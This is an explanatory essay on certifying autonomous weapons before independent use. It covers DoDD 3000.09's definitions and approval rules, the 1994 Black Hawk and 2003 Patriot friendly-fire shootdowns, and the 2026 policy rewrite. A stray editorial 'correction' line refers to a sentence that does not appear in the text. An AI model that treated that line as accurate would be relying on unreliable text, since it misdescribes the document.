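# Certifying Autonomous Military Systems Before They Operate Independently

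## What certification means for a machine that decides for itself

In military use, certification is a formal decision by a named authority, based on evidence, that a system may carry out stated tasks under stated conditions. Armed forces certify aircraft, missiles and radars before using them in combat. They use quite different procedures to decide whether a person is fit to fly the aircraft or fire the missile. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Neither set of procedures fits it well, because it is equipment that does part of the work for which militaries have always qualified a person.

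### Clearing equipment, qualifying people

To certify equipment, engineers specify in writing what it must do, testers measure whether it does so, and an official accepts the remaining risk and approves it. For aircraft, the approval concerns airworthiness, which the Department of the Air Force's policy directive *DAFPD 62-6* (2025) defines as the property of an aircraft configuration "to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. The approval therefore applies to one configuration of hardware and software, and a changed configuration may need to be reviewed again.

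*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) describes the US Navy's process, in which a branch of Naval Air Systems Command must grant a flight clearance before naval personnel operate a new airframe, weapon or piece of software. Specialists, each with authority over one technical field, review the evidence in that field, which may be a detailed engineering analysis, performance data or sometimes only an expert's opinion. Their separate approvals contribute to one clearance for the whole aircraft. Weapons also go through their own safety review. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) explains that this review covers storage, handling, transport and use, and that missing a measurable safety threshold can send a system's whole programme back for re-evaluation.

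People are certified differently. A Navy pilot who wants to become a helicopter aircraft commander, the person in charge of the aircraft, spends about three years in a fleet squadron. During that time, the candidate must qualify as second pilot, complete a syllabus, log enough flying hours and pass an oral examination before a board. Costello and Xu count 17 training events and 36 flight hours for one skill on the syllabus, landing in an unprepared zone such as a field beside a highway or a gap between buildings. Even when a candidate has met all these requirements, the commanding officer withholds the designation until he or she trusts the candidate's judgement when things go wrong. Periodic check flights afterwards confirm that the pilot still meets the standard.

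Costello and Xu call this a trust process, in contrast to the engineering process that clears the aircraft. No commander has seen the candidate face more than a small part of what combat may bring, which seems like little evidence for such a grave decision. Relying on it is tolerable because the commander can take so much for granted about people. A pilot who has dealt sensibly with several emergencies will probably deal sensibly with a new one, because common sense carries over.

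The two approvals also depend on each other. When the Navy clears an aircraft, it certifies that a *qualified pilot* can safely complete the mission in it. The engineering evidence can leave out judgement because a person will supply it, either from the cockpit or from a remote control station.

Now suppose an aircraft chooses both its own route and its own target. Software that chooses the route has already been flight-tested. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) recounts test-flying the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed US Air Force jet. Its software had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a mapped area and work out which way to turn to stay there. At one point it made an inappropriate turn, and Search overrode it with a pre-planned heading. The Air Force does not let the software select targets or release weapons, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. The same aircraft would also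 search the area for enemy launchers and attack any it found.

Engineers could clear the airframe, the engine and the missile rack as they always have. But no specification gives the right answer when the aircraft finds a launcher parked beside something that might be a bus. That decision takes judgement, which the Navy assesses through a syllabus, an oral board and a commander's trust, all of which depend on the candidate being human. Search makes this point about wingmen. With a person, one can say what a reasonable person would assume, whereas software with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" can still fail because of a bug in the latest update.

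Older uncrewed aircraft avoided the problem by deciding very little. If the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter loses its radio link, it flies to a point chosen before take-off and lands there without assessing the spot, and a human operator remains responsible for it. Certification becomes difficult when the machine makes the assessment itself. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, analysed flight tests of an autonomous system doing a pilot's task. The system succeeded under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a commanding officer would have been relying on trust. The tests covered one system on one task, and better software may do better.

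### Where autonomy begins

The most widely used definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's approval rule for such weapons. They classify weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may also track the target, rank it against others, time the shot, and steer itself in at the end. An *autonomous* weapon selects the target itself. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that needs no permission to engage but is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

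These lines are less firm than they look, and they were disputed in 2026 after a presidential memorandum in June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. One dispute concerns the term "specific group". Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published that summer, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The article finds no clear answer in the directive as to whether the operator has still selected the targets if the swarm hunts them down one at a time. The same drones, running the same code, could therefore be classified either way.

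Another dispute is over what counts as the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still picture the drone or the missile when they read the definition, although the software that fuses sensor data and assigns drones to tasks increasingly chooses the target. They would count that software as an autonomous weapon system whenever it can select and engage targets without a human. The directive's wording seems to support them, since it defines a system by what it does rather than what it is made of.

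Bondar and Mande's definition would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is so broad that it might include planning tools that only advise a commander. But a narrower definition is dangerous for certification, because if one program picks the targets and another flies the drone, testers who examine only the drone have not tested the decision to attack.

### Envelopes, tests and learned behaviour

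A system's approval to act covers a limited range of conditions, called its *operational envelope*: places, weather, targets, enemy action, faults and tasks. Costello and Xu use a small envelope for a self-landing helicopter. The software may pick its own landing spot within the limits, but it reverts to predetermined behaviour when it reaches one.

*Verification* establishes that a system meets its specification, and *validation* establishes that it does what its users need in the real setting. Software that attacks every vehicle matching a written description, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if the description also fits ambulances. Testing divides along similar lines. *Developmental testing* looks for faults and measures performance during design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out the Pentagon's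 approach to it for autonomous systems. *Operational testing* has typical military users operate the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works in combat use.

How hard a machine is to certify depends on where its behaviour came from. A reviewer can read the rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Learned behaviour has no written rules to read, because engineers adjust a model against examples or simulated trials until its outputs are good enough. Learning and autonomy are separate properties. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, long before today's learned models, finds and destroys enemy radars by itself and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. But learning changes how an operator can interpret unexpected behaviour. Search notes that when rule-based software does something nobody programmed, the operator can assume a fault. A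 learned agent may instead have found a good solution that the operator had not thought of.

Nobody can test an autonomous system exhaustively, even with more money or range time. Its behaviour depends on the whole situation it faces, and just ten conditions with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, even ignoring the order of events. Engineers can test a wing at some combinations of speed and load and use a theory of airflow to predict the rest, but learned software has no comparable theory. Department of Defense guidance on AI-enabled systems warns that small variations in input often produce chaotic changes in what the system does, so good results at two neighbouring points may reveal little about the space between them. Testers also cannot list every situation in advance. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) points out that autonomous systems work in environments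 without clear boundaries, which can change abruptly and may include adversaries. An enemy who studies the weapon will look for situations the testers missed.

### A proposal in two halves

Under one proposal, a system's sponsors must demonstrate, before the system operates independently, that it performs across its whole operational envelope. The proposal assumes that the system will still make some mistakes, which the military would handle as it handles human ones, by finding the cause, correcting it and returning the system to duty.

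Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, proposes a strict performance standard called "meaningful human certification". People would certify the target in advance, and the weapon would have to be proven significantly better than humans in similar circumstances, both at identifying targets and at responding to events within the rules of engagement. The essay judged the computer vision of 2019 far short of this standard, but the standard does not depend on that assessment.

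Testers sample only part of a system's operating envelope, so someone must decide how far the results apply to the rest. That decision depends partly on how many trials are needed for a given level of confidence, and partly on the standard the system is held to. "Better than a human" is an ambiguous standard, because a system can beat people on average and still do much worse than they do in some conditions. Topcu and colleagues add that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so evidence from one theatre of war may be less convincing in another. The Pentagon's directive refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, rather than eliminating them, and expressly rejects minimising risk by never engaging at all.

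An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. It is also the error that matters most for the other half of the proposal. Treating it like human error is appealing because armed forces accept that pilots make mistakes, and a pilot whose mistake has a correctable cause can often retrain and fly again. Requiring machines to be faultless would ground them all, including any that erred less often than the people they replaced.

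Whether the comparison with human pilots holds depends on how much one error reveals about the rest of the fleet. A pilot's lapse usually says little about the rest of the squadron, whereas a software flaw is present in every copy and will cause each one to fail in the same way in the same circumstances. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it means that grounding only the aircraft that erred would make no sense. A correction also reaches every copy, which no retraining course can achieve, but it changes the software, so some of the evidence behind the original approval may no longer apply.

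Investigators would first have to find the cause. Topcu and colleagues note that this is easier when a system always takes the same action in the same state, since engineers can then replay the failure. But a replay may not explain the failure, because a learned model may repeat its mistake exactly without revealing a reason that anyone can understand. Even before that, investigators would have to determine whether a mistake occurred, and according to Search, operators have no guidance for telling whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

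*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, finds that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central in each of its cases. Human error at the controls also played a part, but the way the systems were created "set end-users up to fail". A review that only retrains the operator and returns them to duty would not address that cause.

*Correction to one garbled sentence under "Where autonomy begins": the sentence starting "On the directive's own wording" should read "On the directive's own wording this seems right, since the test concerns what a system does and not what it is made of."*

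## Two friendly-fire disasters: the Black Hawks of 1994 and the Patriot missiles of 2003

In April 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq after visually misidentifying them as Iraqi. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British bomber and a US Navy fighter that their computers had classified as incoming missiles. The official investigations make it hard to describe the first accident simply as human error or the later ones simply as machine error.

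### The Black Hawks

From 1991, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. Each day, F-15 fighters had to search the area by radar before any other coalition aircraft could enter. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that circled over Turkey, directed the coalition's flights and identified unknown aircraft. US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried supplies and officials in the zone. Their schedules were so uncertain that the daily flight order listed their times only "as required".

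On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawk helicopters were already inside the no-fly zone over northern Iraq when two F-15s arrived to clear the area. This account follows *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. The crew of the AWACS radar plane knew the helicopters had gone in, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots picked up slow-moving contacts on radar, tried without success to identify them electronically, and twice reported this to the AWACS. The controllers did not mention the Black Hawks either time, although the AWACS had been receiving friendly signals from them for several minutes. The helicopter crews heard none of these exchanges because they were on a different radio frequency.

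The electronic check should have shown that the helicopters were friendly. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, one aircraft transmits a coded query and a transponder on the other replies automatically. IFF has several modes, each with its own codes. In Mode 1, the Black Hawk crews were using the code for flying outside the zone, while the F-15s were querying with the code for inside it. Other Black Hawk crews routinely did the same, and nobody had told them it was wrong. Mode 4, which is encrypted and more trustworthy, should still have worked. On the day of the accident, the lead pilot stated that he had received a friendly Mode 4 reply to his first query. Nine days later, he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to a glitch. Neither the Air Force nor GAO could establish why the fighters received no lasting reply.

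That left a visual check. Each pilot made a single pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot, worried about ground fire and hitting the ground, looked for three or four seconds. He identified the Black Hawks as Hinds, the attack helicopters that Iraq flew, which have weapons where the Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman, who had looked for two or three seconds from farther away, answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people aboard the helicopters died.

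The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS, could also have stopped them, because he had authority to call off any engagement. Standing orders required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. The F-15 pilots had read the orders but did not contact him. He knew about the intercept but did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to attacking. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an officer in the same post who told them to break off. The task force's commander also suspected rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill. Two F-16s were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later. The helicopters threatened nobody, and the mission director estimated that the F-15s could have left to refuel and still caught them before they crossed the 36th parallel.

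### How many causes

The Air Force's accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks and described the cause as "a chain of events". The chain began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters, continued with the failure to integrate Army helicopters with Air Force flying and the AWACS crew's mistakes, and ended with the two pilots. A separate Air Force task force named just two breakdowns in crew performance: the controllers did not give an accurate picture, and the pilots misidentified the target. An official who worked on the disciplinary investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

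The board made mistakes. Its president attributed the missing reply to the helicopters' use of the wrong Mode 1 code, but Air Force analysts later found that, with the settings the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed a reply whatever code the helicopters used. The board also repeated testimony that the officer aboard the AWACS had no power to stop the attack, although better-informed witnesses had contradicted it. GAO judged that neither error undermined the overall finding, but the errors did affect how blame seemed to be divided between the helicopter crews and the fighter pilots.

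The military investigated 14 officers but court-martialled only one, the AWACS senior director, who was acquitted. Both pilots received reprimands, and in 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified them from aviation service for three years.

Hundreds of corrective measures followed, most of them unrelated to the pilots' eyesight or judgement. Commanders put helicopter flight times into the daily order, tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. Every aircraft needed spoken confirmation that its Mode 4 transponder worked before it entered the zone. The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994, and later increased their number from 28 to 40.

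### The Tornado

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks, using the object's flight path and whether it answers an IFF query. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise every shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's later definition. During the 2003 invasion, Patriots were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

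In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft became a target because its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types found worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen showing a missile coming straight at them.

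The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started and found nothing wrong. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, which the RAF's inquiry thought made the accident more likely. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and the crew could not see the wider air picture.

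The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training focused on recognising threats and covered little about false alarms. The crew launched, killing both men aboard the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed.

The crew had followed their rules. US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The RAF's inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the Patriot was programmed, staffed or used. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

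### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, American commanders wanted an extra check before any Patriot fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A system left in automatic mode then could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next accident. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led an Army study of its operators after the war.

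On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars that operate close together and follow the same aircraft, because their pulses can combine into a false trajectory. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was designed to destroy its target by hitting it, using its own seeker in the final approach. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who died.

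Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings, according to a *Washington Post* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The published summary stated that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report from December 2004, noted that the summary gave no further detail. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought that this recommendation reflected hindsight bias and that the crews had done what they were trained to do.

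He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the accident proved him right. Still, his account explains how an order to get ready became an order to fire, and the public summary does not. Both accounts may be correct, and soldiers may have broken a procedure whose purpose the automatic mode had already defeated.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

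The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are more ambiguous. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or unclear cases. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the mode at all.

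In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was impressed with the system. It then cut operator training and required less experience of operators.

Psychologists call this over-reliance on automation, in which operators stop making checks because the machine has usually been right. Here the Army taught operators to rely on the machine, although the term suggests a lapse on their part. Trust also made sense for the war the designers planned for, a heavy missile attack in which most tracks would be hostile and hesitation would get people killed. In 2003 almost nothing in the sky was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, compared nine Iraqi ballistic missiles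 with some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

Even a very accurate system can be dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. The Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties, but by Hawley's count those shootdowns were 2 of the system's 11 engagements. A crew whose screen showed a missile therefore had far more reason to doubt that identification than the computer's accuracy alone would suggest, and their training had not covered this. The system did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success.

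The board's remedy was to give operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. This is sensible but limited, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. *Machine Failing* also doubts that more experienced operators would have prevented much, given how little time and information they had. Hawley adds that under close human control, operators could not keep up with a mass missile attack.

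After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was safe only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. The Army later added oversight to launch decisions, taught crews how to question the system's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. As of 2017, however, training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Tests of software upgrades continued to produce the same kinds of incident, especially when events departed from the script.

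### Where the causes lay

Nobody had tested some of the conditions that contributed to these accidents. The standby procedure was at most ten days old when it failed, and no test programme had covered it. *Machine Failing* describes the ghost tracks as relatively unpredictable and hard to discover during development. After the 1994 accident, the accident board reconstructed the encounter by filming an F-15 as it approached a Black Hawk from various heights and distances. A similar trial beforehand might have shown how little a pilot could see in one fast pass.

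Other conditions had been tested, but in the wrong setting. Pilots who flew the same two F-15s just before and after the Black Hawk accident had no trouble with their IFF, and the laboratories that later took the sets apart found nothing to explain the failure. The Tornado's transponder passed its check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The RAF's commander-in-chief responded by recommending that each aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, much as the Americans had begun doing in northern Iraq in 1994.

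Training contributed to both disasters in opposite ways. The F-15 pilots departed from rules they had read, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed theirs, and stricter obedience would not have helped. An examiner certifying that crew in early 2003 would have checked, among other things, that they trusted the computer and fired promptly. An Army inquiry later criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Such training produces operators who, much like the software, fail in situations they weren't prepared for.

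The two disasters were most alike in their organisational causes. In each case, somebody had information that the people firing needed. The AWACS crew knew about the Black Hawks, and friendly signals were reaching their equipment. Other units had a wider view of the sky than the Patriot battery, and the planners who set the Tornado's route home had not allowed for the Patriots' positions and range. Certifying each pilot, aircraft and battery separately would have missed these failures, because they arose in the connections between units. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defence systems were far from routinely sharing and matching their tracks, although commanders tended to assume they did.

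Calling the Black Hawk case human error and the Patriot case machine error leaves out much of what happened in each. The Black Hawk case also involved an electronic failure that nobody ever explained. The Patriot case also involved the people who wrote the broad criteria, the people who taught crews to trust them, and an officer whose order did more than he intended. How far back an investigator traces the causes depends on what the investigation is for. The officer who considered charges against the AWACS crew advised against negligent homicide because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". Stopping there may be reasonable when deciding whether to prosecute, but it is a poor way to prevent the next accident, since the controllers were there partly to keep pilots from making that mistake. Anyone who proposes to handle a machine's errors as the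 military handles a pilot's will also have to decide how far back to look.

The people responsible already knew about several of the causes. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Operational testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but, as *Machine Failing* recounts, the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. Part of the reason was that the Patriot's developers left most evaluation until the design was nearly complete, when changing it was slow and expensive. In an earlier round of Patriot development, Congress's auditors had found that the Army was going ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. More testing before the war would have revealed little new about the confusion between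 aircraft and missiles, because testers had already found it and nobody with the authority to hold the system back had acted.

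## The Pentagon's approval rule for autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a rule that names the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the original. Any of these officials can hold a weapon back, whereas nobody held back the Patriot.

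The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often said it does. The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they may do so before launch, when they decide where, when and why to use the weapon. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text contains no such requirement, which would make most of its review of autonomous weapons unnecessary.

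### Which weapons need senior approval

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. The drone would patrol a square ten kilometres on each side for up to 40 minutes. It would use a camera and software trained on pictures of mobile missile launchers to search for them, and dive on the first one it recognised. The enemy would often jam its radio.

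Because the munition picks its own target, it needs senior approval. Fairly small changes to the design or the mission would alter that.

| Version of the munition | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects one launcher and the munition homes in on it | No | Semi-autonomous |
| The munition searches the box and selects a launcher itself | Yes | Autonomous |
| The operator can switch between those two modes | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
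| It guards a staffed base against incoming drones, and an operator can stop it | No | Exemption for supervised local defence |
| It jams the launcher's radar and has no explosive | No | Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| It carries only a camera | No | The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms |

The local-defence exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment to stop attacks that could overwhelm a defence through their speed or number. These weapons may protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed craft on deployment. Exempting such weapons is understandable because a crew under missile attack has very little time. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, would probably qualify too. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003,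 but this kind of weapon could still skip the senior review because the exemption depends on the intended target, and the Patriots were meant to hit missiles.

Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review. The organisation developing the weapon makes the first decision on whether an exemption applies, and Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to require it to document that decision before development and again before fielding. A working group advises on request. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, purchasing, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. The directive does not explicitly give the group power to demand a review of a weapon that its developer has classed as exempt.

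Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive unless it counts as a weapon system itself. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Early in that war, American forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not blame AI for the mistake, but the strike shows how errors can occur before a weapon selects a target. The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon would bring that earlier stage under review.

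### From design to fielding

Three officials must approve the munition before formal development begins: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Formal development starts at a purchasing decision called Milestone B for a major programme, and after the preliminary design review for anything smaller. The officials examine the design and the plans because little can be tested at this stage.

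They check that the design lets a commander exercise judgement. For the munition, this probably means the commander sets the box, the time limit and the type of target, and knows enough about what else is in the box to decide whether to launch. The munition must complete its attack within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If its radio is jammed, it cannot get that input, so it needs a safe way to end the engagement, such as disarming itself and crashing at a spot the crew picked before launch. A design that attacked the most likely remaining target as the battery ran down should not pass.

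The officials must also verify that the design and the plan for using it together account for risks to "non-targets". Better recognition software may distinguish a launcher from a crane truck, but protecting a clinic beside a real launcher requires a rule about where commanders may place the box. The officials also need a preliminary legal review, a plan for following the department's ethical principles on AI, and a test plan whose standard reflects how much harm an unintended engagement could do.

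The Army then builds and tests the munition. Testers must set it against an adversary who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. For this weapon, those might include inflatable decoys, netting and false navigation signals. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, attack the software as a hacker would, and confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

The directive sets no acceptable error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. This vagueness is defensible, because a munition that hunts launchers in an empty desert should not have to meet the same error rate as one that works over a city. But it also allows two groups of officials to reach opposite decisions from the same test results. The Pentagon's test guidebook offers methods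 for producing the evidence, but officials still have to judge whether it is enough.

The Army must get senior approval again before it can field the munition, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research. The officials now look for demonstrations instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the munition under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and programmers must have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The Army also needs a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures. It must certify that its operators have had suitable training, but nobody vouches for the munition's own judgement as a commanding officer vouches for a pilot's.

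"Fielding" means putting a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use, however the Pentagon bought it. The Army could fly the munition in exercises and experiments without the second approval. It should not be able to send a batch into combat without that approval by calling the deployment an experiment.

### When the weapon changes

Suppose crews find after a few months that the munition sometimes attacks crane trucks after all, and engineers retrain its software on more pictures. The directive requires further checks after any change made since the first round of operational testing, to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features. These checks should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

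The amount of further testing depends on the kind of change. The directive describes a weapon by its operating states and a matrix showing which states can lead to which. For the munition, the states might be searching, tracking, attacking and aborting. Each new or revised state needs extra testing. A change to the matrix, such as letting the munition go from searching straight to attacking, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

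This scheme is hard to apply to software built with machine learning. Retraining can change which trucks the munition attacks without changing its states or the connections between them. The Congressional Research Service takes the rule to require new tests when machine learning alters a system's operating state. That is surely the intention, but a developer could argue that retraining a model alters no state and so requires no new tests.

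The weapon goes back to the senior officials when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" and take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Hunting fuel trucks instead of launchers would presumably count, but retraining the munition to recognise launchers in snow might not. The directive does not define "substantially". A strict reading could burden the officials with every monthly update, while a loose one could let a series of small updates produce a very different weapon from the one they approved, without another review.

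The directive also requires fast correction, which conflicts with careful retesting, especially against an enemy who changes decoys every few weeks. Engineers may find the cause of a mistake in one day and fix it the next, but gathering evidence that the repaired weapon is safe takes longer. This delay complicates any plan to treat a machine's mistakes like a pilot's.

Much of that evidence passes through the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the standards for realistic testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met the standard. The director also decides what data the services must collect after fielding and how much retesting a changed operating state needs. In a memorandum of May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people,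 about half its previous staff. Any further cut to its budget would weaken the directive, even if the text stayed the same, because the services, which want the weapons, would judge more of their own tests.

### Waivers and what Congress learns

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any of the four officials who take part in them. If enemy launchers were firing at American bases every night, for example, the Army might not want to wait for approval, and a waiver would let the munition go forward without either senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules or the services' duty to conduct legal reviews.

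The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which may have broader waiver powers. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so in principle the board could waive its testing rules too, unless the strategy makes an exception for weapons.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or a successor to it. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress does not vote on the waiver, and a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees hear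 of it. The law may not cover waivers from the Barrier Removal Board, because it applies to waivers "under" the directive and the board's authority comes from elsewhere.

Earlier laws require the secretary to tell the committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and to explain the reasons. They also require the secretary to send the committees a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 added a requirement that the report cover legal reviews.

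The public learns much less. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it reviews. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell how long approval takes or how often officials refuse it, though these facts would settle much of the argument about whether the review is too slow.

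### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue an updated directive and required annual reviews of it. The memorandum gives few specifics about what the update should contain. The new directive must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's wider policy, which includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing. Either a much looser directive or a slightly revised one could arguably comply.

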